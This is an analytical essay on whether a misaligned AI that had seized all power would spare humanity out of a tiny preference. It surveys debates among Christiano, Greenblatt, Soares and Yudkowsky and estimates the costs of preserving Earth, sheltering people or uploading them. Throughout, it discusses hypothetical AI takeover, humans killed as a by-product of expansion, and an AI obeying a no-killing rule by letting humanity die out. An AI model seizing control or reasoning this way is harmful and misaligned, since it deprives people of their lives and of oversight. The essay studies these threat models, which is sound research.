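# Slight kindness in a misaligned AI: whether it would protect people, and in what form

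## From indifference to slight kindness

An agent has slight kindness if it prefers to help weak beings but would devote only a tiny share of its resources to them. AI safety researchers discuss this in connection with misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended. Some expect that a misaligned AI far more capable than humanity would kill everyone if it gained control. The basic argument for this is about an AI that does not care about people at all. Others think a misaligned AI that powerful might well care a little, and that this could be enough for it to spare people, since a few billion people need almost nothing compared with the resources of a civilisation spreading through space.

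The disagreement is easiest to see by asking what would happen to people if an AI held all the power. Its machines do everything that human workers used to do, so people have nothing to sell to it, and they have no weapon or off switch to threaten it with. Nearly all of its aims have nothing to do with people, but it also faintly wants them to get what they want, and would give up to about a trillionth of its resources for that.

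An AI gets into this position through a takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt defines this as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, unless they get it by paying people under deals that the AIs largely keep. The case here also assumes that people are useless to the AI, because an AI that needed them would have selfish reasons to keep them alive. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers worlds in which humanity has progressively fewer advantages. In the first, people can impose credible sanctions on the AI. In the next, the AI is too strong to punish but still competes with rivals for human output. The third has no rivals, and in the last, a powerful AI has no long-term stake in humanity's future. Only the last world resembles the case here.

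Gains from trade do not guarantee that a superintelligence would keep people alive. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in which the stronger country trades its buns for the weaker country's hot dogs, cutting its own work from 26 hours to 25 and the weaker country's from 50 to 45. The calculation assumes that both workforces continue to exist. It does not show that a worker produces more than someone else could produce with the land and sunlight that keep the worker alive. Ricardo's law did not keep horses from being sent to the glue factory after cars arrived.

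### Why complete indifference would be fatal

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares (2023) argues that an AI with no regard for people would not need to hate them to kill them. It could burn living things for fuel. Soares recalls that a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight falling on it, though he warns that he had not checked this for years. The extra energy would let the AI think, build and launch its probes sooner. Launching earlier would put more galaxies within reach, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant ones out of range. Each delay slightly reduces the matter and energy that an expanding civilisation could ever reach, which are called its reachable resources or cosmic endowment.

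The AI could also kill everyone without touching the biosphere. If it enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches nearly all the light, Earth would freeze. Christiano, the alignment researcher whose comments are the main source for the other side of this debate, thinks rapid industrialisation would kill people first by wrecking the climate and the rest of the human habitat. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them seems easier to him than watching them for ever.

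Soares argues that the AI could take both the Sun and the biosphere. Although Earth holds little compared with the asteroids and the Sun, the AI would take the biosphere as long as this yielded more energy than it used. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault's $170 billion does not by itself give him a reason to hand a stranger $77. He could spend the money on a cookie, but Yudkowsky writes that this depends almost entirely on the condition "if he wanted to."

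*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) expresses the argument in economic notation. People live on consumption, C. The AI maximises another good, C†, such as paperclips, and diverts all energy and materials to making it. With no C left, humanity's probability of survival is M(t) = 0 for all t ≥ 0, and its expected lifespan, ET, is also zero. Both results follow directly from the assumption that the AI takes everything immediately, so the model makes the claim precise but adds no new reason to believe it.

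The argument requires an AI that always has a use for more energy. One that wanted only a few gigawatts of sunlight would not be dangerous for this reason. Yudkowsky concedes that he relies on this assumption. He argues that if a company's AI ran off to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count that as a failure and build another. He also expects an AI with a hundred miscellaneous wants to have at least one that more energy would always serve, and points out that even a lazy AI might find it convenient to build a successor that is not lazy. Greenblatt allows that some AIs might dislike rapid expansion, but if several share power, it would take only one group that favours expansion for it to happen, unless the others coordinate or fight to prevent it. The commercial argument is probably more convincing if one imagines many powerful AIs, since it is weak evidence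 about any particular AI and stronger evidence about what happens after developers have built a great many.

The two sides are close on what would happen if AIs were completely indifferent to people. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." Greenblatt thinks that human extinction is unlikely even after a takeover, but he writes that if AIs had effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive, whether their own or one that others gave them, all humans would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Christiano also thinks it possible that sheer indifference would lead to human deaths, but he doubts that an AI would be so indifferent. In his view, sparing people would be such a small burden on an AI that even a tiny preference for or against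 their survival would outweigh it.

Soares had said in the post that he was not arguing that point there. He added only that getting an AI to care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

### What counts as slight kindness

Christiano gave the usual definition of kindness in 2023, in comments under another of Soares's posts. An agent's kindness is roughly the share of its resources that it would use to help weak agents get what they want. He also described it as the weight of this preference against the agent's other preferences and, for an agent that works like an economy of smaller agents, as the fraction of those that are kind. He defined these measures informally, and they need not agree. For example, an agent can give a preference a small weight and still spend nothing on it.

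The weak agents in the definition are those that happen to exist. Christiano illustrated this with cows. Someone who only likes how cows look might prefer an artificial object designed to look even more like a cow, but someone who is kind to cows wants these particular cows to have what they want, and tries not to do anything to them that they would find crazy or perverse if they understood it. Similarly, an AI that liked having human-like things around would not be kind in Christiano's sense, even if it devoted a great deal of resources to them.

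Christiano also distinguished slight kindness from strong benevolence. A slightly kind agent would make a trivial effort for a weak species but not a large sacrifice. He was disputing the idea that an AI would care so little about people either way that it would use them for their atoms. His argument did not cover spite, and he did not deny that an AI might strongly want something incompatible with human survival.

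Christiano also left out bargains. Some writers argue that an AI might spare people because distant civilisations would reward it for doing so, possibly through acausal trade, in which each party acts on its prediction of what the other would do, without communicating. An AI that spared people for such a reward would be responding to someone else's power, which Christiano did not count as kindness. Greenblatt's "small motivations" are broader, since they include rewards from others as well as the AI's own preferences. Evidence that AIs are unlikely to care about people for their own sake would therefore count against Christiano's argument but only part of Greenblatt's.

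Slight kindness also offers little protection against some of the ways a takeover could kill people. An AI still fighting for control might kill people to improve its chances, and Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motive would do little to prevent this. The same goes for an AI that actively wants people dead. He thinks such a motive might be enough when it only has to outweigh the inconvenience of keeping people alive during industrial expansion. In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano likewise ranks war between AIs, killing by weaker AIs during a takeover, and preferences that clash with human survival as more likely causes of death than pure indifference. For this reason, the case at the start of this section is set after the fighting has ended.

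*Pico* is the metric prefix for a trillionth, and "pico-kindness" means devoting about a trillionth of one's resources to being kind. Christiano estimates that for humanity as a whole, this would be about $100 a year. For an AI that controlled a billion galaxies, each with a hundred billion stars, it would be a hundred million stars. Christiano thinks humans devote well over a millionth of their resources to the preferences of weak creatures, and he sees no good reason to be confident that AIs would devote a million times less.

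Soares accepted that if an AI cared enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that current humans would have an enjoyable future. But he objected to the word "kindness" because it suggests that the recipient will be glad of the help. He used "pseudokindness" instead for a concern with weak agents' preferences in some sense, which may not be a sense that those agents would want.

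The new name marks a gap in the definition, because "what people want" could mean several things. An AI might go by what people say, what they choose, or their extrapolated volition, which is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished to be. It might serve them as living bodies or as uploads, which are digital emulations of their brains. It might also settle for wireheading, which means directly producing a signal of satisfaction, such as pleasure or approval, instead of what the signal normally tracks. Soares thinks most ways of filling in the definition turn out badly for people. Christiano thinks an agent that sincerely tries to help people will usually notice that they object to being killed.

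### The debate since 2023

The exchange began on the forum LessWrong in 2023, when Soares published his post on indifference and another arguing that an AI will not acquire broad-minded, cosmopolitan values by default. Christiano replied at length under both. On 23 September 2024, MIRI (2024) posted on its site an essay by Yudkowsky answering a popular claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The next day a LessWrong user reprinted much of the 2023 exchange in the hope of getting a fuller argument, and by the end of the month others had added posts on comparative advantage and on whether people could trick an unaligned AI into sparing them. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In its online supplement, the page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives the answer "Not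 in the way that matters." Greenblatt's notes, published the same month, give a much more hopeful view of survival. Levin discussed them in 2026 in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, also from 2026, examines the related question of whether natural selection among AI systems would keep favouring those that treat people well. It cites Samuel Butler's suggestion that machines might be kind to humans because they would depend on humans for their existence, and finds that this protection weakens as AI learns to manage without human help. The all-powerful AI does not depend on people at all, so they have only its preferences to rely on.

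If the AI does have its trillionth of kindness, people's fate depends on whether it would act on so faint a preference, given the resources that sparing them would take and what else it could do with those resources. Their fate also depends on what would satisfy the preference. An untouched Earth might, but so might a small enclosure, a set of stored minds, or people whom the AI had altered until they were content.

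## What keeping people alive would cost

### Sunlight and power

Of the resources an AI would give up to keep people alive, sunlight is the easiest to calculate, because the amount depends only on Earth's size and distance from the Sun. Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight of area πr², where r is Earth's radius. At Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so Earth's share is r²/(4d²). With r = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a little under half a billionth. An AI that enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere would give up this fraction of the Sun's output if it left a gap for Earth.

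Ordinary daylight on Earth takes about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI compares this to $77 out of Arnault's $170 billion, which is the same fraction, to argue that people don't buy everything that is very cheap for them. He adds that if Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on. The comparison leaves open whether an AI would want to keep people alive at all. For an AI that does care slightly about people, it shows only how much of the Sun's output would go to leaving them ordinary daylight.

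Lighting a whole planet with sunlight is a wasteful way to keep people alive, since hardly any of the light ends up in their food. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth, and two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky uses the 800 gigawatts to argue that an AI that wanted to keep people alive would not need a large solar system.

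People need more than the energy their bodies use, but a trillionth of the Sun's output would still meet much of that need. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a trillionth of this is 3.8 × 10¹⁴ watts, or some 48 kilowatts for each of 8 billion people. That is about thirty times the 1.5 kilowatts each that humanity controls today, based on the total of about 12 trillion watts given by Ord (2021) in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Even if the AI had to grow all their food under lamps, and only one per cent of the lamps' power ended up in what people ate, feeding each person would take 10 of those 48 kilowatts. The rest could go on heat, air, water and the permanent watch over people that Soares thought would be more trouble than killing them.

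An AI willing to use a trillionth of the Sun's output on people could therefore support everyone comfortably, but leaving Earth in normal daylight would take more than that. If the AI had enough other stars, a trillionth of its energy would cover daylight too. Ord estimates that all the starlight a civilisation could ever harness comes to about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or 10²⁰ times the output of the Sun. Earth's daylight is about five parts in 10³⁰ of that. Leaving Earth intact would also mean forgoing its material, which is about three millionths of the Sun's mass and less than one part in 10²⁶ of the mass of all the stars within reach.

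### The cost of starting later

Right after a takeover, the AI's mines, factories and power plants are all on Earth, among people, and it needs these facilities to build the machines that will let it expand beyond Earth. If it has to work more carefully to avoid killing anyone, its expansion starts later. Greenblatt thinks this delay is probably the largest loss the AI would take by keeping people alive.

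Leaving a gap in the Dyson sphere would hardly delay the AI. If it needed ten years at the Sun to build and launch its probes, and the speed of that work were proportional to its power supply, giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the power would add about a seventh of a second. Slowing industry on Earth enough to keep the climate survivable could cause a much longer delay.

Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why an expanding civilisation cannot make up for a late start. Gravity holds our small group of galaxies together, but the space between such groups is expanding, and the expansion is getting faster. Light that left Earth today could never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. If it left a year later, the limit would be about one light year closer, and any galaxies in between would be permanently out of reach.

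The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so taking one light year off a radius of 16.5 billion light years removes about 3/(16.5 billion) of the volume. That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. He estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are now within reach and that about three move out of reach in an average year, though in practice whole groups and clusters would do so at once. A one-month delay loses a twelfth as much as a one-year delay, which is one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy.

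At Ord's rate, an AI willing to give up a trillionth of everything within reach could accept a delay of about 44 hours, and one willing to give up a billionth could accept five years.

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Galaxies lost on average |
|---|---|---|
| 44 hours | 1 trillionth | 0.015 |
| 1 month | 17 trillionths | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 200 trillionths | 3 |
| 5 years | 1,000 trillionths (a billionth) | 15 |

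Ord thinks there is little reason to hurry. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting around a billion years would lose 20%. He points out that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. He was writing about human civilisation, but the same holds for a patient AI that wants to end up with as much as possible. Such an AI might well spend longer improving its probes than saving people would take.

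The share of reachable matter lost to each year of delay hardly depends on how fast the probes can go. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but a year's delay would still put about one part in 5 billion of it out of reach. The share depends much more on dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion accelerate. Ord assumes that its density stays constant, which fitted the evidence he had, though he could not rule out alternatives. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies the AI could reach, and the expansion would not carry any of them out of reach during a delay. If dark energy grew denser, it would eventually tear even galaxies apart, leaving the AI less time overall.

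Stars also keep burning while the AI waits. The Sun radiates away about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its mass each year. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. An AI that could use this method would lose only about a trillionth of the energy it could get from the Sun for each year it waited. An AI that could only collect starlight would lose about one part in ten billion of a Sun-like star's light each year, because such a star shines for around ten billion years. That would raise the total loss from a year's delay by about half, but the total would still be well under a billionth.

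In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually have. This agrees with Ord's figures, on which a month's delay loses a sixtieth of a billionth and a year's delay loses a fifth of a billionth. Christiano likewise thought a month was more likely than a year. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, which corresponds to a delay of between five years and 44 hours. He added that on MIRI's view of how quickly a superintelligence would develop, the delay should be only hours or days. If he is right, the people who are most pessimistic about AI should also expect sparing humanity to cause the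 shortest delay, because an AI that can rebuild industry in days can presumably build shelters in days too.

These are guesses about machines that nobody has built. Christiano calls the calculation complicated, and neither he nor Greenblatt works through it. But the difference between a day and a month matters a great deal for the AI in the opening case, which would give up at most a trillionth of its resources. It would accept a delay of up to 44 hours. A month's delay would use 17 times as much as it is willing to give up, though that is still a tiny share of its resources by most standards. If Christiano's other comparison is a better guide, and AIs turn out to care about weak creatures nearly as much as humans do, they would give up a millionth of their resources or more, and the length of the delay would hardly matter.

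All of this assumes that the AI doesn't care when it gets what it wants. Greenblatt makes an exception for AIs that are in effect impatient. If an AI values everything 10% less for each year of waiting, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes for by about 0.8%, roughly half a billion times the reduction from lost galaxies. He adds that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient AI has less to gain from a long campaign and more reason to accept a deal with people now.

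Protecting people could also require a larger sacrifice if AIs are racing each other. A delay of a few days would have almost no effect on the total that the AIs end up with, but it could greatly change how much each one gets. An AI that stopped to protect people might lose a substantial part of its share to a rival that didn't. The rivals would all be better off if they agreed to pause together, so this danger arises only if they can't coordinate.

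### From a preserved Earth to stored scans

An AI can save time by keeping less of what people have now. Greenblatt ranks preserving Earth as the most demanding option, followed by keeping people physically alive without the planet, and then keeping them only as uploads. Storing scans without ever running them would be slightly less demanding still.

To preserve Earth, the AI would have to build most of its industry elsewhere. A reader commenting on the notes by Redwood Research's Greenblatt said this could be a serious handicap, because an AI that began its Dyson sphere with material from Earth could go at full speed, whereas one that started on the Moon and moved on to Mercury would face delays that are harder to avoid. Greenblatt replied that growing mainly in space should delay the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. A three-year delay would lose the AI 600 trillionths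 of the reachable resources, which is still less than a billionth.

Shelters would let the AI use up the planet while keeping people alive. Greenblatt suggests that it could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build them, then move everyone in. It would pause its other work only as much as needed to keep environmental damage from killing people before they were moved. After that it could finish its expansion and improve the shelters as it grew richer. He expects this to take less than a year, and probably less than a month if AI progress is fast. Moving 8 billion people in a month means moving about 3,000 every second. That is far beyond any government, but an AI able to take apart a planet might manage it. The AI would lose only the time it spent paused, and it could do much of the moving while its factories were running.

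Another commenter thought the AI could have to give up much more if it cared about whales and chimpanzees as well as people. There are a great many animals, and their ecosystems would be hard to untangle and move into shelters. Greenblatt thought it natural for an AI to care more about people's preferences than those of other creatures, but he accepted the point. If an AI cared about animals too, preserving Earth might be its only practical option.

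Greenblatt first estimated that keeping people alive only as uploads might take about a trillionth of resources, and possibly less, compared with somewhat under a billionth for preserving Earth. The lower figure seems plausible if one considers upkeep, because a running program needs no farmland or air. One commenter was surprised that the two estimates differed by only a factor of a thousand, since the AI would have to support living people for generation after generation but could leave stored minds switched off.

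Greenblatt answered that the AI would lose more from the delay at the start than from people's upkeep. Giving people an entire star after a few decades would take much less than 10⁻²⁰ of a patient AI's resources. By Ord's estimates, one star is between 10⁻²³ and 10⁻²¹ of the stars within reach. Uploading people would also involve a delay, because the AI would have to round them up and scan their brains before its industry killed them. Greenblatt thought that this delay and the one for shelters were both small and about equally long.

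This makes his original figure of a trillionth for uploads look too low, unless scanning is extremely quick. To stay within a trillionth, the AI would have to scan everyone on Earth while losing no more than 44 hours. For the same reason, the AI would save little by uploading people who would rather keep their bodies.

Storing scans of people without running them would still require rounding people up and scanning them. The AI would save only the power needed to run the scans, which is hardly anything once it can draw on a star. A commenter expected the AI to leave the uploads paused because that would use fewer resources. Greenblatt replied that running some of them would use so few resources that any motive for doing so would probably be enough.

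| What the AI keeps | What mainly delays it | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Building its industry in space | Under 600 trillionths, probably under 200 |
| People in shelters | Building shelters and moving people in | Probably under 17 trillionths, very likely under 200 |
| Running uploads | Rounding up and scanning people | About 1 trillionth at first; on Greenblatt's later view, similar to shelters |
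| Stored scans | Rounding up and scanning people | Slightly less than running uploads |

The figures in the table are Greenblatt's estimates of the delay, converted at Ord's rate, except for the first figure for uploads, which Greenblatt gave directly. Only the first row clearly differs from the others, and even that difference might be only months.

### A small share of a very large total

A tiny share of the reachable universe can still be an enormous amount of resources. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that if preserving Earth takes a billionth of the reachable universe, the AI might be giving up an entire galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars that it could have used for something it wanted more. Ord's count of reachable galaxies makes the objection stronger, since a billionth of them would be 15 to 20 galaxies.

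The AI would lose many stars even with the options that sacrifice least. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is near the low end of Ord's range of 10²¹ to 10²³. On that estimate, the AI would lose about 33 billion stars by delaying a month, or four for every person alive. If it delayed a year, it would lose fifty per person. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight might delay the AI by only a seventh of a second, but it would still lose around 1,800 stars.

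Another commenter made a similar objection about the matter in people's bodies. He assumed that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10³⁵ operations a second, and that a person would need about a hundred times their own weight in supporting material to live in minimal comfort, or 8,000 kilograms for someone weighing 80 kilograms. The AI would then give up about 10³⁹ operations for each second it kept that person alive, which he estimated would take all of today's computers three billion years to perform. He concluded that the AI would not keep anyone in a biological body. But 8,000 kilograms for each of 8 billion people is about 6 × 10¹³ kilograms, only three parts in 10¹⁷ of the Sun's mass.

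Greenblatt does not dispute these amounts, and he agrees that a billionth of the AI's resources would be very large in absolute terms. He thinks an AI could still care about people in a way that made it willing to give up that share, however much else it could do with those resources. The commenters who pressed him expected the AI to compare saving people with the best other use of the same resources.

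## How a small preference turns into spending, or does not

Whether people would survive that comparison depends on what it means for an AI to care a little. An AI that cares very faintly about people might still spend resources to keep them alive, while one that likes having them around almost as much as anything else it could have might never do so.

### Four ways of caring a little

Suppose an AI has just taken over, and its growing industry will soon make Earth uninhabitable. It could build shelters first and move everyone in. At Ord's rate, if this delays its expansion by a month, it loses about 17 trillionths of its reachable resources, or a quarter of a galaxy; a year's delay loses about 200 trillionths, or three galaxies. Other things being equal, the AI would rather people lived, but whether it builds the shelters depends on how it weighs their survival against its other aims.

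It might give people a budget share. Let x be the share of its reachable resources that goes to its main aims and h the share it gives up for people, so that x + h = 1. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on people. The AI tries to make U, its overall satisfaction, as large as possible, where

U = (1 − w) ln x + w ln h.

The natural logarithm, ln, rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so the first resources the AI spends on people add far more to U than later ones. U is highest when spending a little more on people would add as much to U as spending the same amount on the AI's main aims, which happens when w/h = (1 − w)/x. Since x and h add up to 1, h = w. The AI therefore spends the share w of its resources on people, and they live if w is larger than the share needed to save them.

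With a weight of 100 trillionths, the AI would accept the month's delay but not the year's. The AI in the opening case has a weight of only one trillionth, so it would accept neither. The formula assumes that every bit of spending does some good, but a shelter that is half finished when the oceans boil would protect no one. If its trillionth were not enough to shelter everyone, the AI might spend it on saving fewer people, or on something that takes fewer resources than shelters.

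An AI that makes a linear comparison behaves very differently. It maximises

U = x + k·h,

where k is the value it gets from a unit of resources spent on people, if the same unit spent on its main aims is worth 1. Moving a unit from its main aims to people gains it k and loses it 1. If k is less than 1, every such move makes the AI worse off, so it spends nothing on people. It makes no difference whether k is 0.01 or 0.999999. If k is greater than 1, the AI spends everything on people. There is no value of k at which it cares a little and therefore spends a little, except by chance when k is exactly 1 and it has no reason to prefer any split over another.

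A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research illustrated this with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 just eats peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Even a shopper who likes some variety might buy their five favourite fruits and never buy their tenth favourite.

The AI might also put a fixed value on human survival. It then maximises U = x + V·s, where x is now the number of galaxies it uses for its main aims, s is 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, and V is the number of galaxies it would trade for humanity's survival. If saving people means losing L galaxies to delay, the AI saves them only if V is greater than L. That threshold is a quarter of a galaxy for a month's delay and three galaxies for a year's.

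These thresholds are high. An AI that valued humanity as much as a million stars would wait less than two minutes to save it, because a galaxy has about a hundred billion stars and each year of delay loses three galaxies. The thresholds also rise with the size of the reachable universe. The commenter with the peaches supposed that one galaxy was a billionth of everything within reach. With a billion galaxies, a month's delay would lose only a sixtieth of a galaxy, and an AI that valued humanity at a tenth of a galaxy would save it. With Ord's 20 billion galaxies, the same AI would let everyone die, because a month's delay would lose more than a tenth of a galaxy.

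Finally, the AI might follow a rule against killing, even if it did not like people at all. Among the plans that kill no one, it would pick the one with the largest x. It would not weigh the delay against people's lives, so it would wait a million years if it had to.

The protection depends on what the AI counts as killing. One LessWrong user argued that an AI that had to act nicely, but had no nice goals, would look for a way to be rid of people without doing anything mean. For example, it might arrange for people to stop having children and wait for the last of them to die. Waiting a century would reduce its resources by about 20 billionths.

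| How the AI weighs people | Example | Accepts a month's delay? | Accepts a year's delay? | Accepts a month's delay if twenty times as many galaxies are within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget share | w = 100 trillionths | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear comparison | k = 0.99 | No | No | No |
| Fixed value | V = 1 galaxy | Yes | No | No |
| Rule against killing | D must be 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

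Most of these AIs would be hard to tell apart by asking them. An AI would choose a world with people over an otherwise identical world without them whether its preference took the form of a budget share, a linear comparison or a fixed value. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes expected the great majority of AIs to choose this way, because humans are so central to their training data. But he thought this left open whether an AI would give up the people for one more solar system of computronium, matter arranged to compute as much as possible.

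The commenter who used the fruit example added a reason to distrust quick answers. Suppose an AI chooses with some randomness, so that its probability of choosing an option is e^u/Z, where u is how much it values the option and Z is the sum of e^u over all the options. It might choose to preserve Earth fairly often in a single quick decision. But preserving Earth takes many steps, and at each one the AI could choose something it likes better. If it had a one-in-ten chance of sticking with Earth at each of ten independent steps, it would finish the job once in ten billion attempts. The real odds might not fall so fast, because once the AI has built the shelters, it has already lost most of the time it could have saved by abandoning people.

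### Would a superintelligence set a budget?

The fruit commenter accused Greenblatt of assuming that an AI that cared slightly about people would give them a small share of its resources. The commenter thought this followed only if the AI valued each additional galaxy so much less than the last that a faint preference for saving Earth could outweigh a hundred billion suns. He thought small motivations fail by default unless something else in the AI's makeup gives them effect, whereas Greenblatt had treated such failures as exceptions.

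Greenblatt answered that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He used the term slight caring to mean that the AI would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and would accept small losses "at the margin of the actual decisions it has to make." He would call the liking for apples a slight preference. He agreed that an AI might prefer to preserve Earth and still decide that a galaxy was too much to give up for it, but this wasn't the kind of caring he meant.

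Defining slight caring to include a willingness to spend resources clarifies what Greenblatt means, but it doesn't make his prediction any more likely to be true. An AI that cares slightly in this sense will spend resources, so the disagreement is about how many AIs would care that way.

The commenter is partly right about diminishing returns. In the budget-share formula, both helping people and the AI's main aims have diminishing returns. If only helping people did, and the AI's main aims were linear, it would maximise U = x + a·ln h, where x is the number of galaxies it spends on its main aims, h is the number it spends on people, and a is a constant. It would spend a galaxies on people, however many it had. So diminishing returns on helping people are enough to make the AI spend something on them, but that spending grows in proportion to its wealth only if its main aims have diminishing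 returns too.

Greenblatt cites people as evidence that this sort of caring is natural. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone would require giving up so little. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano lists other causes to which most societies would willingly devote more than a trillionth of their resources, such as treating fictional characters well and respecting culturally important gods whom hardly anyone involved believes in. Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not spare people, since to it they would just happen to have been using the matter first.

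The fruit commenter saw this as scope insensitivity, the human failing of valuing something hardly any more when there is vastly more of it. He thought humans arguably do care in shares, but that a superintelligence was particularly unlikely to. He expected training for capability to remove scope insensitivity, because an AI that was insensitive to scale in general would be worse at a great many things. He also thought caring in shares was a bad fit for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which the AI learns from rewards for what it does.

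The argument about capability is weaker than it looks, because an AI can count galaxies accurately and still value each new one less, without inconsistency. Confusing a thousand factories with a million would make an AI bad at its job, but reserving a billionth of its resources for people would barely handicap it. Training that selects for ability would therefore correct mistakes about scale much more strongly than it would remove a preference that uses so few resources.

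His point about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. If an AI earns twice as much reward for doing twice as much of something, it might learn to value that thing in a roughly linear way. But an AI never has to choose between humanity and a galaxy during training, and nobody knows how it would extend its habits to such a choice. Greenblatt claims only that it isn't obvious that every advanced mind would end up with nearly linear preferences about the final arrangement of matter. He adds that the alternatives might be very inhuman. He expects a kind of caring that doesn't depend on exactly how large the cosmic endowment is.

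The commenter did accept that caring in shares makes sense for a parliament of sub-agents, a mind whose decisions come out of bargaining among many parts with different aims. Christiano pictures something similar when he measures an agent's kindness by the fraction of its sub-agents that are kind. Such a mind can care in shares even if none of its parts has diminishing returns. Suppose some parts want only h and the rest want only x, and they settle on the outcome that maximises x^(1−w)·h^w, where w is the bargaining power of the kind ones. If both sides would get nothing without an agreement, this is a weighted version of the solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Taking the logarithm gives the budget-share formula, so people get exactly the share w.

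A bargain like this could also secure a delay. The kind sub-agents cannot get one by just taking their own share of the galaxies, because slowing industry on Earth delays everyone's expansion. But if they held a billionth of the AI's resources, they would have about sixty times what they needed to compensate the others for a month's delay.

This probably also explains much of the human evidence. Humanity spends money on whales and old churches largely because some people care a lot about whales and others about churches. Very few individuals divide their income among a million causes. A society of AIs with varied aims might spend in the same way, but a million copies of one AI would not have varied aims just because there were many of them. Even an AI that starts out with a mixture of motivations might not keep it. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought there was about an even chance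 that AIs reasoning about their own goals would end up maximising only the strongest one. He suggested that the pressure to settle on stable goals might favour a single dominant motivation over a mixture.

A small preference can also lead to spending if the AI's larger preferences run out of uses for resources. If an AI wanted exactly a trillion paperclips, everything left over would go to people, even if its preference for them were linear with a tiny k. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against counting on this. They argue that giving an AI some humanlike values is different from giving it the full set at a low weight that takes effect once its other values are satisfied. They think people will flourish only if flourishing people are part of the outcome the AI most prefers among those it can reach.

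### What could stop an AI that does set a budget

An AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people might still not save them, because it might have a great many other small preferences. In the budget-share formula, the weights on all its aims must add up to 1, so the more aims it has, the smaller each weight tends to be. An AI that divided its resources equally among a quadrillion aims would accept a delay of only about two and a half minutes for people's sake. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes described such an AI. It sincerely tried to give people their small fraction, but it had so many other things to give similar fractions to that the galaxies lost to delay far exceeded people's allowance. Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI makes much the same point about Arnault, who could not afford to buy everything he might want at $77 each.

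Other small preferences do more direct harm when they compete for something that cannot be shared, such as Earth. Christiano suggests an AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. The fruit commenter listed preferences that might lead an AI to remake the planet and kill everyone on it, such as curing cancer, maximising obedience to the law, or creating plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. He asked why an AI that acts on small motivations would act on the one people want rather than on any of these.

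Greenblatt replied that he had allowed for motives that would lead an AI to kill people, though he considers them unlikely. He added that an AI could destroy Earth for some other purpose and still keep people alive with fairly few resources. It could then build the data centre and still keep people in the shelters. But an AI that wanted a world without crime might not keep people alive, if the simplest way to get such a world is to have no people in it.

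Small preferences can also reinforce each other. If an AI wanted to record every species before its industry destroyed them, it could do so during the same month it spent building shelters, and both preferences could give it a reason to delay. The outcome for people depends on how many of the AI's other small preferences require treating Earth gently at the start and how many require clearing it quickly. Neither Greenblatt nor his critics try to estimate this.

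Soares described a different problem in his 2023 reply to Christiano, which is that an agent can fail to spend even a trillionth of its resources on something if there is a similar option it values more. He said he might spend $5 on satisfying the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to "ascend" and learn the meaning of friendship, which would fit better with everything else he values.

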